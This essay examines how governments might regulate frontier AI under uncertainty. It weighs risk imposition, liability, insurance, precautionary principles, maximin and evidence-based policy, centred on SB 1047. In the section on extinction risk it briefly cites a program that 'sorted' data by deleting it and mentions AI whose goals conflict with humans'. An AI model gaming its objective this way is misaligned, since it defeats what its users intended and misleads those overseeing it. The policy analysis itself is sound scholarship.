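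Under this rule, a developer could not defend a release just by showing that its total benefits exceed its total risks. Somebody would have to show that the people exposed get a fair share of the benefits. A patient whose doctor uses the model may well get a fair share, but a villager without internet access probably does not, even though both could catch the same engineered disease. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and the meaning of "equitable" is open to dispute. A developer could reply that cheap chatbots and faster medical research already give most people a fair share.

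A speed limit also has a simpler justification that doesn't require any particular driver to have wronged anyone. Hansson imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely averages out, so the rule will save about 100 lives. He points out that the argument fails for unique or very rare events. It therefore gives stronger support to checks on AI medical advice, where the same error may recur in thousands of conversations, than to checks against a single catastrophic attack. For such an attack, some people prefer maximin reasoning, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

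Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that exposing someone to risk needs a justification because it affects the person's autonomy. If somebody lays traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe paths, even if he misses every trap and never learns of them. A speeding driver likewise makes the road unsafe to cross for a few seconds, whether or not anyone notices.

A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell (2013) was unconvinced by the argument that a risk harms people by limiting their options, because a risk "limits" options only metaphorically. A pedestrian who crossed as planned and arrived unhurt did everything she wanted. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Rowe also denies that a risk harms anyone when it is defined, as Oberdiek defines it, by the evidence a reasonable person would have. The critics are probably right that the pedestrian lost very little.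 But a government can justify a speed limit without finding a victim of every risky act, since Mill requires only that damage be probable.

These theories still need some way to separate serious risks from trivial ones, and probability alone does not provide it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, compares a neighbour who makes toast, which might start a fatal fire, with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. If the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance of death falls to 1 in 600,000. Bystanders may still use force to stop him, but not to stop the neighbour. Smith thinks this is because a death from making toast would need some further explanation, such as faulty wiring, whereas a death from roulette would not.

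By this test, speeding is a serious risk, because nobody would be puzzled if a car going twice the speed limit killed a pedestrian. An AI-assisted attack would usually take more explaining, since someone would have to want it, obtain the materials and succeed. Under Smith's account, releasing a model could therefore count as low-risk even when the expected number of deaths is high. That could change if testing has shown that the model readily supplies the steps an attacker lacks.

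Smith uses an example from the philosopher David McCarthy to show another weakness of rules that consider each person separately. A man can dump a chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people. If a right protects people only against high risks, the river looks better, although the chance that somebody is harmed there is about 63 percent. Catastrophic risk from AI is spread even more thinly. Ten expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example of an attack, would give each of some 340 million Americans a yearly risk of about 1 in 34 million. Each person would have only a weak complaint, so a legislature has to consider the total risk.

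### Why payment after the harm may not be enough

A government that may act on risk alone can still leave harm to the courts, since a company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

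Countries have speed limits even though injured pedestrians can sue, because the driver may have few assets or may flee before anyone reads his number plate. The engineers who set the limit may also know more about accidents on that road than the driver does.

A company that couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause has less incentive to take care, even when it knows the risk exactly. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $15 million would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. This would reduce the expected damage from $50 million to $5 million, saving society three times what the safeguard costs. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected payment would fall by only $900,000, from $1 million to $100,000. A company that considered nothing else would not buy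 the safeguard.

A richer company might buy the safeguard, which would be worth buying for any developer with at least $16.7 billion to lose, even though that is only a third of the possible damage. Reputation and conscience also give companies some reason to buy it, and managers may not want to risk destroying their own company. Even so, liability gives the weakest incentive to companies that can do far more damage than they could pay for.

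The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick noted that the duty to pay compensation fails to deter when the expected cost of getting caught is lower than the expected gain from getting away with it. Suppose leaving out a filter saves a company $2 million but is certain to cause $10 million of harm, and a trial would cost the company another $1 million. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the expected cost of getting caught is $1.1 million and the expected gain from getting away with it is $1.8 million. Liability deters the company only when the chance of being caught exceeds about 15 percent.

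Victims sometimes cannot prove their case even when everybody knows who is responsible. Hansson describes a company whose chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. About fifteen of them fall ill, ten of whom would have done so anyway. The probability that the chemical caused any one patient's illness is only a third, and civil courts normally require more than a half. All fifteen could therefore lose, although the chemical made five of them ill.

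### The four considerations applied to frontier AI

The strongest of Shavell's reasons against early rules is that developers usually know more than regulators about how they trained a model and how it behaved in testing. Suppose a regulator orders every developer to spend $15 million on a filter for questions about pathogens. A company whose model knows almost no biology would gain nothing from the filter, and a company whose model is dangerous mainly because it can break into computers would have spent the money on the wrong safeguard. Under liability, each could spend the money on the dangers its own model poses. Newsom objected to the same kind of mistake when he criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by cost and computing power.

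But knowing about a risk doesn't necessarily give a developer a reason to reduce it. The developer in the worked example knew every figure and still had no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Developers may also lack information that a government has, such as secret intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons. And a regulator's lack of knowledge is a better argument against detailed technical orders than against disclosure laws, which would give the regulator more information.

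A developer can usually afford to compensate a customer who lost money because a model gave bad advice, and most large developers could pay for many such mistakes. But if a court valued each life at $10 million, an attack that killed 100,000 people would lead to claims of $1 trillion, probably more than any AI company could raise after such a disaster.

Liability works badly for some harms already on record, as well as for catastrophes that have not happened. Customers who lose money know whom to blame, but harms that go unrecorded or untraced rarely reach a court. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake, for example, may be unable to tell which model produced it. If a model had demonstrably helped someone carry out an attack with a pathogen, its developer would still argue that the attacker alone was responsible for the crime.

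Administrative cost counts against early oversight when the danger is rare, because reviewers must examine harmless models too, whereas courts spend money only when somebody sues. If developers released 40 frontier models a year and each review cost $5 million, the reviews would cost $200 million a year. If they halved a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, they would prevent only $25 million of expected damage a year. They would prevent $500 million if the disaster cost $1 trillion. The case for review therefore depends on estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence, though the cost is easier to control if the law covers only a few developers.

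Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. Frontier AI belongs in both groups, because the same model may give one user bad tax advice and help another make a weapon. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) recommends using the two together, because regulators lack knowledge and liability deters companies less when they can't pay or might not be sued. For AI, this would mean setting rules in advance for the most serious hazards and relying on lawsuits for most others.

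### Repairing liability instead

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts could do much more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers pay for certain harms even if they took reasonable care. He also wants courts to use punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, in a new way. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the damages would reflect the catastrophic risk. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

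Suppose a release has a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $10 million. To make the developer bear the disaster's full expected loss through damages for the smaller accident, a court would have to add $1 billion to the $10 million award.

An American court probably could not do that. Judges traditionally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could change that rule, but the Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the extra payment would be $90 million, and the developer would expect to lose $9 million instead of $100 million.

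The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before any catastrophe, because otherwise there is no earlier lawsuit in which to charge for the risk. When a smaller accident does occur, the court has to estimate how close it came to being a disaster, and opponents of early regulation say nobody can make that kind of estimate. The court would at least have a real event to study, which is an advantage over a legislature that has only forecasts.

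Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. In the worked example, an insurer that covered the full $50 billion could reduce the premium by up to $45 million for a developer that installed the $15 million safeguard. Insurance would restore the incentive that the developer's limited assets had removed, but only if the insurer could check that the safeguard worked. Otherwise, the developer would pay the same premium with or without the safeguard, and might take less care because the insurer would pay for the damage.

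Car insurers set their prices using data from millions of past accidents. An insurer of frontier AI has no such data on mass casualties, so it would have to guess, charge much more to cover the uncertainty, or refuse to sell. Insurers also have limited assets, and a $1 trillion claim would ruin both the insurer and the developer. The state would probably have to cover the largest losses, and it would then need to judge the risk itself.

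Compulsory insurance can also restrict a developer before any harm occurs. A developer that could not buy cover would have to keep its model off the market even though the model had hurt nobody. Nozick was troubled by the same kind of case when he asked whether society may forbid people to act because they are uninsured. Anyone who prefers compulsory insurance to early oversight has accepted that risk alone can justify a restriction, and would leave much of the decision about when to impose one to insurance companies.

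## The precautionary principle and its critics

Nobody can tell a legislature considering rules for frontier AI how likely a disaster is. The precautionary principle is a family of principles for such cases, which share the idea that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before protecting people against serious harm. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace its first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea used a version of it to regulate pollutants. Supporters often cite asbestos, which was not proven to cause lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

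### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

The only excuse for delay that this rule bars is scientific uncertainty. A government may still do nothing because protection costs too much or because it has more urgent problems. Turner and Hartzell point out that even a person who takes a risk without any precautions complies with the rule, as long as he doesn't cite uncertainty in his defence. They think the drafters were responding to sceptics about global warming who wanted to postpone limits on emissions.

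A similar rule for AI would not have affected Newsom's veto of SB 1047, since he objected to how the bill selected models. It also would not clearly have excluded Lofgren's objection, because she said there was little evidence of mass casualties, which is a stronger claim than saying the evidence fell short of full certainty.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) states that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The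 statement also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

The two versions would settle the earlier case of inconclusive pathogen tests differently. Under the Rio wording, the regulator may not use the doubt as a reason to delay cheap safeguards, but the developer can still sell the model. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer has to keep the model in the laboratory until there is enough proof that it is safe.

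Supporters of the precautionary principle want developers to prove safety only up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics often assume that the principle requires proof beyond all doubt, which no developer could supply, but the article calls this a misconception. The Wingspread Statement doesn't specify a threshold.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a danger. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it, but a company whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to test. Arcuri's 2007 proposal, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would divide the burden by requiring people who want regulation to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company to supply information about its product before getting approval.

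Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the chance that it causes human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on human rights law, which they say obliges states to protect life. They add that experts generally agree that the chance of extinction is above zero, even though nobody knows how large it is.

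Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and their conclusion depends on that content. If the principle in international law amounts to the Rio wording, it removes an excuse for delay but does not create a duty to act. The duty would then have to come from the right to life, and a court would have to accept that this right covers a danger of unknown probability.

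### Three parts of every version

The philosopher Neil Manson found a common structure in these principles, which Turner and Hartzell set out. Every version has a damage condition, which specifies the harm to avoid, and a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm. It also has a remedy, the action to take when both conditions hold. Changing any part produces a different principle. Here are three versions for a model that might coach an untrained person through making a pathogen:

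| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Mass casualties | Some tests point to a danger, but experts disagree | Nobody may cite the disagreement as a reason to put off cheap safeguards |
| Intermediate | Mass casualties | Tests show that the model supplies steps an amateur lacks | Outside experts review the model, and the developer restricts access to those answers |
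| Strong | Any harm to health | Nobody can rule the harm out | The developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe |

SB 1047 was closest to the intermediate version, although its testing duty required less evidence of danger than its ban on release.

"Precaution" can mean very different remedies. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm, and repairing the damage afterward. For the pathogen hazard, these could mean not training the model, filtering its answers, stockpiling vaccines, or setting up a compensation fund. Two legislators who both support precaution could still disagree about which of these to require.

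The knowledge condition is also hard to set. If regulators demand very little evidence, almost every activity qualifies. Turner and Hartzell warn that if regulators demand a lot, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. For example, a rule that required proof that a model had helped in a real attack would not be precautionary.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong versions are incoherent. In *Precautions & nature*, he writes that no reasonable person could object to the weak ones. The strong version he attacks requires regulation "whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

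Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle on the ground that every option carries the kind of risk it forbids. Releasing a model might help someone make a pathogen. Banning it might deprive researchers of help in developing a vaccine. Testing its knowledge of dangerous biology creates records that thieves could steal. The strong version therefore forbids all three options and gives a legislature no guidance.

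He also has a psychological explanation for why people overlook this problem. According to a summary on the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, people tend to trust what is natural over what is new, and they dislike losses more than they enjoy gains. An epidemic that someone started with AI would be a loss with visible victims, whereas a vaccine that nobody developed would be a missed gain, and nobody would know whom it could have saved. This may explain why the strong version appeals to people, but it doesn't show that any particular fear is unfounded.

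Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, since most versions apply only to severe dangers. They also say his argument assumes the risks of regulating and of not regulating are about equal, which was not true in many historical cases. This is a good answer for asbestos, but people disagree about how the two risks compare for frontier AI.

Another common reply is that the principle should apply only once the evidence of harm passes a fixed minimum. The philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that this doesn't solve the problem, because regulation can also cause harm, and the evidence for that harm may pass the minimum too. If good studies suggested that a model could help an attacker, and equally good ones suggested that withholding it would lead to many deaths, the principle would still recommend both restricting the model and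 releasing it.

Steel also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger that a precaution addresses. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection should also consider that overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A legislature that considered only engineered pathogens would make the same mistake.

Sunstein's critics have a stronger case on the weak versions. People do use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, as they did in many of the historical cases behind the principle. Steel thinks the weak version also limits the methods a government may use. Cost-benefit analysis, for instance, weights each outcome by its probability. If nobody knows the probabilities, a government that insists on such an analysis first may never act, so under the principle it should use another method.

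Sunstein himself accepts a stronger precautionary principle for catastrophes. He therefore disagrees with many defenders of precaution mainly about how bad and credible a danger must be to justify precautions, and what a government may give up to avoid it.

### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed restricting the precautionary principle to a narrow set of cases. In those cases, he argued, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule, called maximin, doesn't require knowing how probable each outcome is.

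Suppose a regulator must choose between letting a developer release a model at once and reviewing it first. If the review finds a danger, the developer releases a restricted version. The numbers show how good each outcome would be for society:

| Option | The model is harmless | The model could help cause an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | −1,000 |
| Review first | 90 | 40 |

The worst outcome is −1,000 for immediate release and 40 for review, so a regulator using maximin would choose review, however small the chance of danger. A regulator who weighted each outcome by its probability would choose immediate release if that chance were below about 1 in 105.

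The maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, can be far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad one, while the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first option, which gives up 8 points in the good case to gain 1 in the bad one, even if the good case is 99 percent likely.

Maximin is also flawed because a far-fetched disaster can reverse its recommendation. Suppose a lobbyist says that a comet may be heading for Earth, and that only this model, released today, could work out how to deflect it. If the comet's impact counts as −2,000, the worst outcome of review falls from 40 to −2,000, and maximin switches to immediate release. An opponent could then imagine an even worse disaster from release, and maximin would switch back to review.

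Manson made a similar objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions against any catastrophe that is merely possible. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. Critics of the wager answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only out of caution. Likewise, any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

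Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to keep maximin within reasonable limits. He would use it only if:

- people cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

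Gardiner's everyday example is home insurance. A homeowner does not know the chance of a fire, would hardly miss the premium and could not afford to rebuild the house. House fires are also a realistic threat. The requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes the comet from the table, because the lobbyist has no evidence that it exists.

A threat can be realistic even if nobody can say how probable it is. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a different version of the principle, would judge whether a threat is plausible by asking, for example, whether it fits what scientists know and whether there are precedents or close analogies. These criteria leave room for disagreement, but they would exclude the comet without an estimate of its probability.

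*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner has found such a core. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

In September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, the law professor Matthew Tokson called AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin strategy. His Lawfare essay, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), was mainly about human extinction. The case for maximin may be different for a smaller catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

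Gardiner's first condition for using maximin is that nobody has reliable probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, say that nobody has them for extinction. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the probabilities, Gardiner's first condition is met, which supports using maximin.

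Tokson's own argument gives maximin less support. He claims that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He thinks people can estimate this figure by multiplying the chance that developers build AI far more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out. If these estimates were reliable, a government could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and would not need maximin.

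These estimates are probably not reliable enough for that. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, their product could range from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. Survey results also vary with the question asked. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Estimates this unreliable meet Gardiner's first condition, but they don't show that the risk is high.

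The second condition is harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about AI's potential benefits. Ethics Unwrapped points to AI's help in developing vaccines and predicting the structure of proteins. Public officials care about the benefits too. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by AI committees in 18 US states and found that the committees consistently emphasized benefits over risks and often discussed the risks only briefly. This is evidence against assuming that policymakers would care little about losing the benefits. The study doesn't show how the committees would choose between those benefits and protection from mass death, because they weren't making that choice.

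How much people would give up depends on the remedy. A ban on all new models might delay treatments for years, which would matter very much to patients who need them. Most patients would lose little from a two-month review of one model. The second condition is therefore plausible for review but not for a long ban.

Even a review fails the condition unless it guarantees an acceptable minimum. The payoffs in the table apply to a review that always finds the danger. If reviewers sometimes miss it, and reviewing lowers the payoff by 10 points, the worst outcome of review is −1,010, slightly worse than the −1,000 for immediate release. Anyone following maximin would reject the review even if it caught 99 out of 100 dangerous models.

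This is a serious problem for Tokson, who writes that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". Under maximin, making a catastrophe less likely does not count in a regulation's favor if the catastrophe remains possible. It would remain possible under any review that a frontier developer could pass by mistake or avoid by moving abroad.

A regulator could avoid the problem by giving the worst outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views of this kind. Suppose that 1 model in 200 is dangerous and reviewers catch nine dangerous models in ten. Weighting the outcomes by probability gives 94.5 points for immediate release and about 89 for review. A cautious regulator might treat the danger as if it were four times as likely, or 1 in 50. The scores would then be 78 for release and about 87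 for review. This rule counts the disasters that review prevents, but it needs at least a rough probability, which maximin was supposed to do without.

Bronwyn Howell doubts that general precautionary rules suit these models. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, she argues that existing frameworks were designed for an older kind of AI that analyses large datasets. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts applications by expected risk and requires strict testing of the high-risk ones. Howell prefers rules for specific applications of the new models. This makes sense for software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, since a regulator can examine how well it performs. It would work less well for the pathogen hazard, because no company sells pathogen coaching as an application.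 The ability is part of a general-purpose model, so someone has to look for it there.

An engineered epidemic that killed 100,000 people would clearly satisfy the third condition, that the other options could have an unacceptable outcome, but bad tax advice would not. Precautions can also have unacceptable outcomes. For example, a long ban could leave researchers without the means to stop a natural epidemic. If both the release and the ban could realistically end in mass death, applying maximin means comparing the two disasters, and the ban is no longer automatically favoured.

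The fourth condition most clearly separates the pathogen hazard from extinction. Testers can ask a model for the steps that an amateur lacks and have biologists check the answers. They can also assess marginal risk by comparing the model's help with what was already available. If the results show that the model provides real help, the danger is realistic even if no one has used the model in an attack.

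Tokson has to rely on looser analogies when he discusses extinction. He cites machines that already beat people at chess and Go, and a program that learned to "sort" data by deleting it. He also notes that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth. These examples make each step toward extinction easier to believe, but they don't show that the steps will occur together. Ethics Unwrapped doubts that anyone knows enough about AI's future dangers to justify applying the precautionary principle. That doubt is reasonable about the whole path to extinction, but much less so about a dangerous skill that testers can measure.

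Gardiner's conditions therefore support reviewing models for the pathogen hazard if the review is cheap and very reliable. They give weaker support to a broad ban meant to prevent extinction, because the ban would sacrifice gains that people value and how AI would cause extinction is more speculative.

### Steel's proportionality

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a possible catastrophe, almost any sensible rule will recommend it. Minimax regret, for example, measures how far each option could fall short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original table, the largest shortfall is 1,040 points for immediate release and 10 for review, so minimax regret picks review, as maximin does.

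The two rules give different answers in the encyclopedia's example. Under minimax regret, the better choice is the option that yields 15 or 5, because it can fall short of the best available result by only 1 point, while the cautious option can fall short by 8. Most real disputes over regulation also involve a hard choice between gains and safety, and Gardiner's easy cases don't show which rule to use in those disputes.

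Steel's alternative starts from the principle that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. He leaves the damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy open so that decision-makers can adjust them to each case, within the limits of proportionality. Steel defines proportionality by two requirements, consistency and efficiency, whereas in ordinary language it means that stronger measures need a more serious or more plausible threat.

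A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Suppose a government adopts the rule "stop any activity that might cause mass deaths" and uses it to ban new AI models. The ban might also cause mass deaths by delaying a vaccine, so the rule recommends against the ban too. To be consistent, the government must change either the rule or the ban.

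The precautionary principle could require more evidence, for example by applying only if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could cause mass deaths. This version might still rule out a ten-year ban, because there could also be some evidence that losing AI tools for so long would cause many deaths. It would probably allow a two-month review, since it would be hard to find evidence that such a short delay would kill people on that scale. The same evidence about a model can therefore justify a review without justifying a ban.

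Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. Suppose banning a model and filtering out dangerous biology questions would both pass that test and meet the government's safety target. The government should choose the filter, because users could still ask the model about everything else. If testers found that users could easily get around the filter, it would no longer meet the target, and the government could consider something stricter.

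Steel would have a government choose a version of the principle by first setting a safety target and then using the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence better than a fixed minimum of evidence does, because Steel judges a precaution's side effects by the same standard as the danger.

His method of judging proportionality leaves politicians to decide how much safety is worth paying for. The consistency test counts a precaution's drawbacks only if they are as serious as the harm it aims to prevent, and the efficiency test compares precautions with each other, not with doing nothing. A review programme that cost $200 million a year would not cause mass deaths, so it could pass both tests if no cheaper programme met the target. Legislators who think that price is too high have to say so when they set the target.

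The economist Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, considers remedies that both protect against a threat and produce evidence about it. The more likely a remedy is to do both, the less evidence he would require before using it. This favours review, because tests of a model's biological skills clearly do both, whereas if training the model were banned, nobody would learn how dangerous it would have been.

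### Permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle

Other writers prefer the opposite default, letting people build and sell new technology unless someone shows that it is harmful. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this permissionless innovation and defended it for AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He equates it with the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, under which policymakers should protect the "freedom to innovate and progress" while planning intelligently for side effects. Thierer would leave most problems to courts, consumer protection law, product recalls and voluntary standards.

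His best argument is that people learn how to make technology safe by using it. Engineers discover a fault, correct it and build a better version, and nobody can predict all the faults in advance. A regulator who requires approval before release may therefore guard against dangers that never appear and miss the ones that do. Requiring approval also slows the corrections. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. Rules for AI could easily go out of date too.

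This argument is persuasive for most software. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, the customer complains and the company fixes it. But people can learn from mistakes only if they notice them, trace them to their cause and survive them. A rejected job applicant may never find out that a program was biased. If a model helped someone engineer an epidemic, improving the model afterward would not undo the deaths.

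Thierer quotes Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone wanting perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. But a pioneering pilot risks mainly his own life, like the man in Mill's example who chooses to cross an unsafe bridge. People who catch an engineered disease did not choose the risk.

Thierer could answer that small failures usually come before large ones. If users can trick a model into helping with petty fraud, its developer learns that the safeguards are weak before anyone asks the model about pathogens. This warning is useful if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it overnight, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall copies already downloaded.

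Review before release can also be a form of trial and error. Testers can try to break a model's safeguards in a laboratory, report what worked and try again after the developer makes changes. They will miss some problems that millions of users would find, so companies still need to monitor models after release. To keep rules from becoming outdated, a legislature can give a testing requirement an expiry date and decide later whether to renew it.

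Thierer makes an exception for the worst dangers, reserving the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. If a danger needs only one of these features, an engineered epidemic also qualifies, although nobody knows how probable it is. Thierer would still require critics to prove the danger with a cost-benefit analysis. But before a model is released, its developer may be the only one able to run the tests this analysis needs.

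## The demand for evidence before regulation

Thierer wants critics to prove that a technology is dangerous before the government restricts it. Many opponents of SB 1047 made a similar demand, usually in the name of evidence-based policy. Set out in steps, the argument for waiting is:

1. Regulating AI is costly.
2. Governments should not impose costly measures without good evidence.
3. Good evidence means observed harm or a measurement of marginal risk.
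4. Nobody has such evidence about the gravest dangers of frontier AI.
5. Regulation should therefore wait.

Few people defend every step, and some of the researchers who insist on good evidence also want certain rules now.

### Who defends which step

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he warns that regulatory overreach could let companies bend the rules to their own advantage and make the United States less competitive. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argue that rules on developing models are hard to define and easy to evade. They also think uncertainty about such rules already discourages open-source releases, favours large firms over startups and pushes researchers towards Chinese models.

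Casado invests in AI, so he has a stake in these costs. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and "should not drive the conversation".

The demand for good evidence also has academic support. Five days before Newsom's veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a high standard if they pursue "highly committal policy". The seventeen researchers feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", but the term presumably covers a ban on releasing a model and not a duty to file a report.

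Casado also claims that the evidence is missing. In December 2024 he wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals, and he gave two examples of false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case.

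These examples are a fair warning against trusting every alarm, but they are weak evidence about dangers that depend on abilities GPT-2 never had. Casado's remark about minimal effects is also out of date for cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and attackers associated with states were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons, however, is still indirect.

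Casado concludes that governments should keep to existing law until they understand the marginal risks. Bommasani and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. In their 2024 statement, they wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. They wanted an early-warning system "as soon as possible" because they expected much riskier models in the near future. Even if every premise in the argument for waiting is true, it justifies postponing only burdensome measures.

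### From demanding evidence to producing it

The 2024 statement ended with four milestones for researchers and policymakers: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found these easy to agree with but too vague to use. A public database of AI risks already existed, for example, and they could not see what else the first milestone required. They worried that opponents of regulation could use such goals to postpone it indefinitely, since nobody could say when the goals had been met.

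In July 2025, the seventeen scholars who wrote the 2024 statement and three others published a more specific version in *Science*. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyse governments. Companies could disclose more about how they reduce risks. Outsiders could test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access they had. The law could also protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

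The 2024 statement set a standard for lawmakers to meet before they acted, whereas the *Science* article asks them to help create the evidence. Bommasani also acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. But the article leaves open how much evidence would justify restricting a model, which was the main point of disagreement over SB 1047.

### What marginal risk measures

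The 2024 statement measures marginal risk, the danger that AI adds, against existing technologies such as internet search engines.

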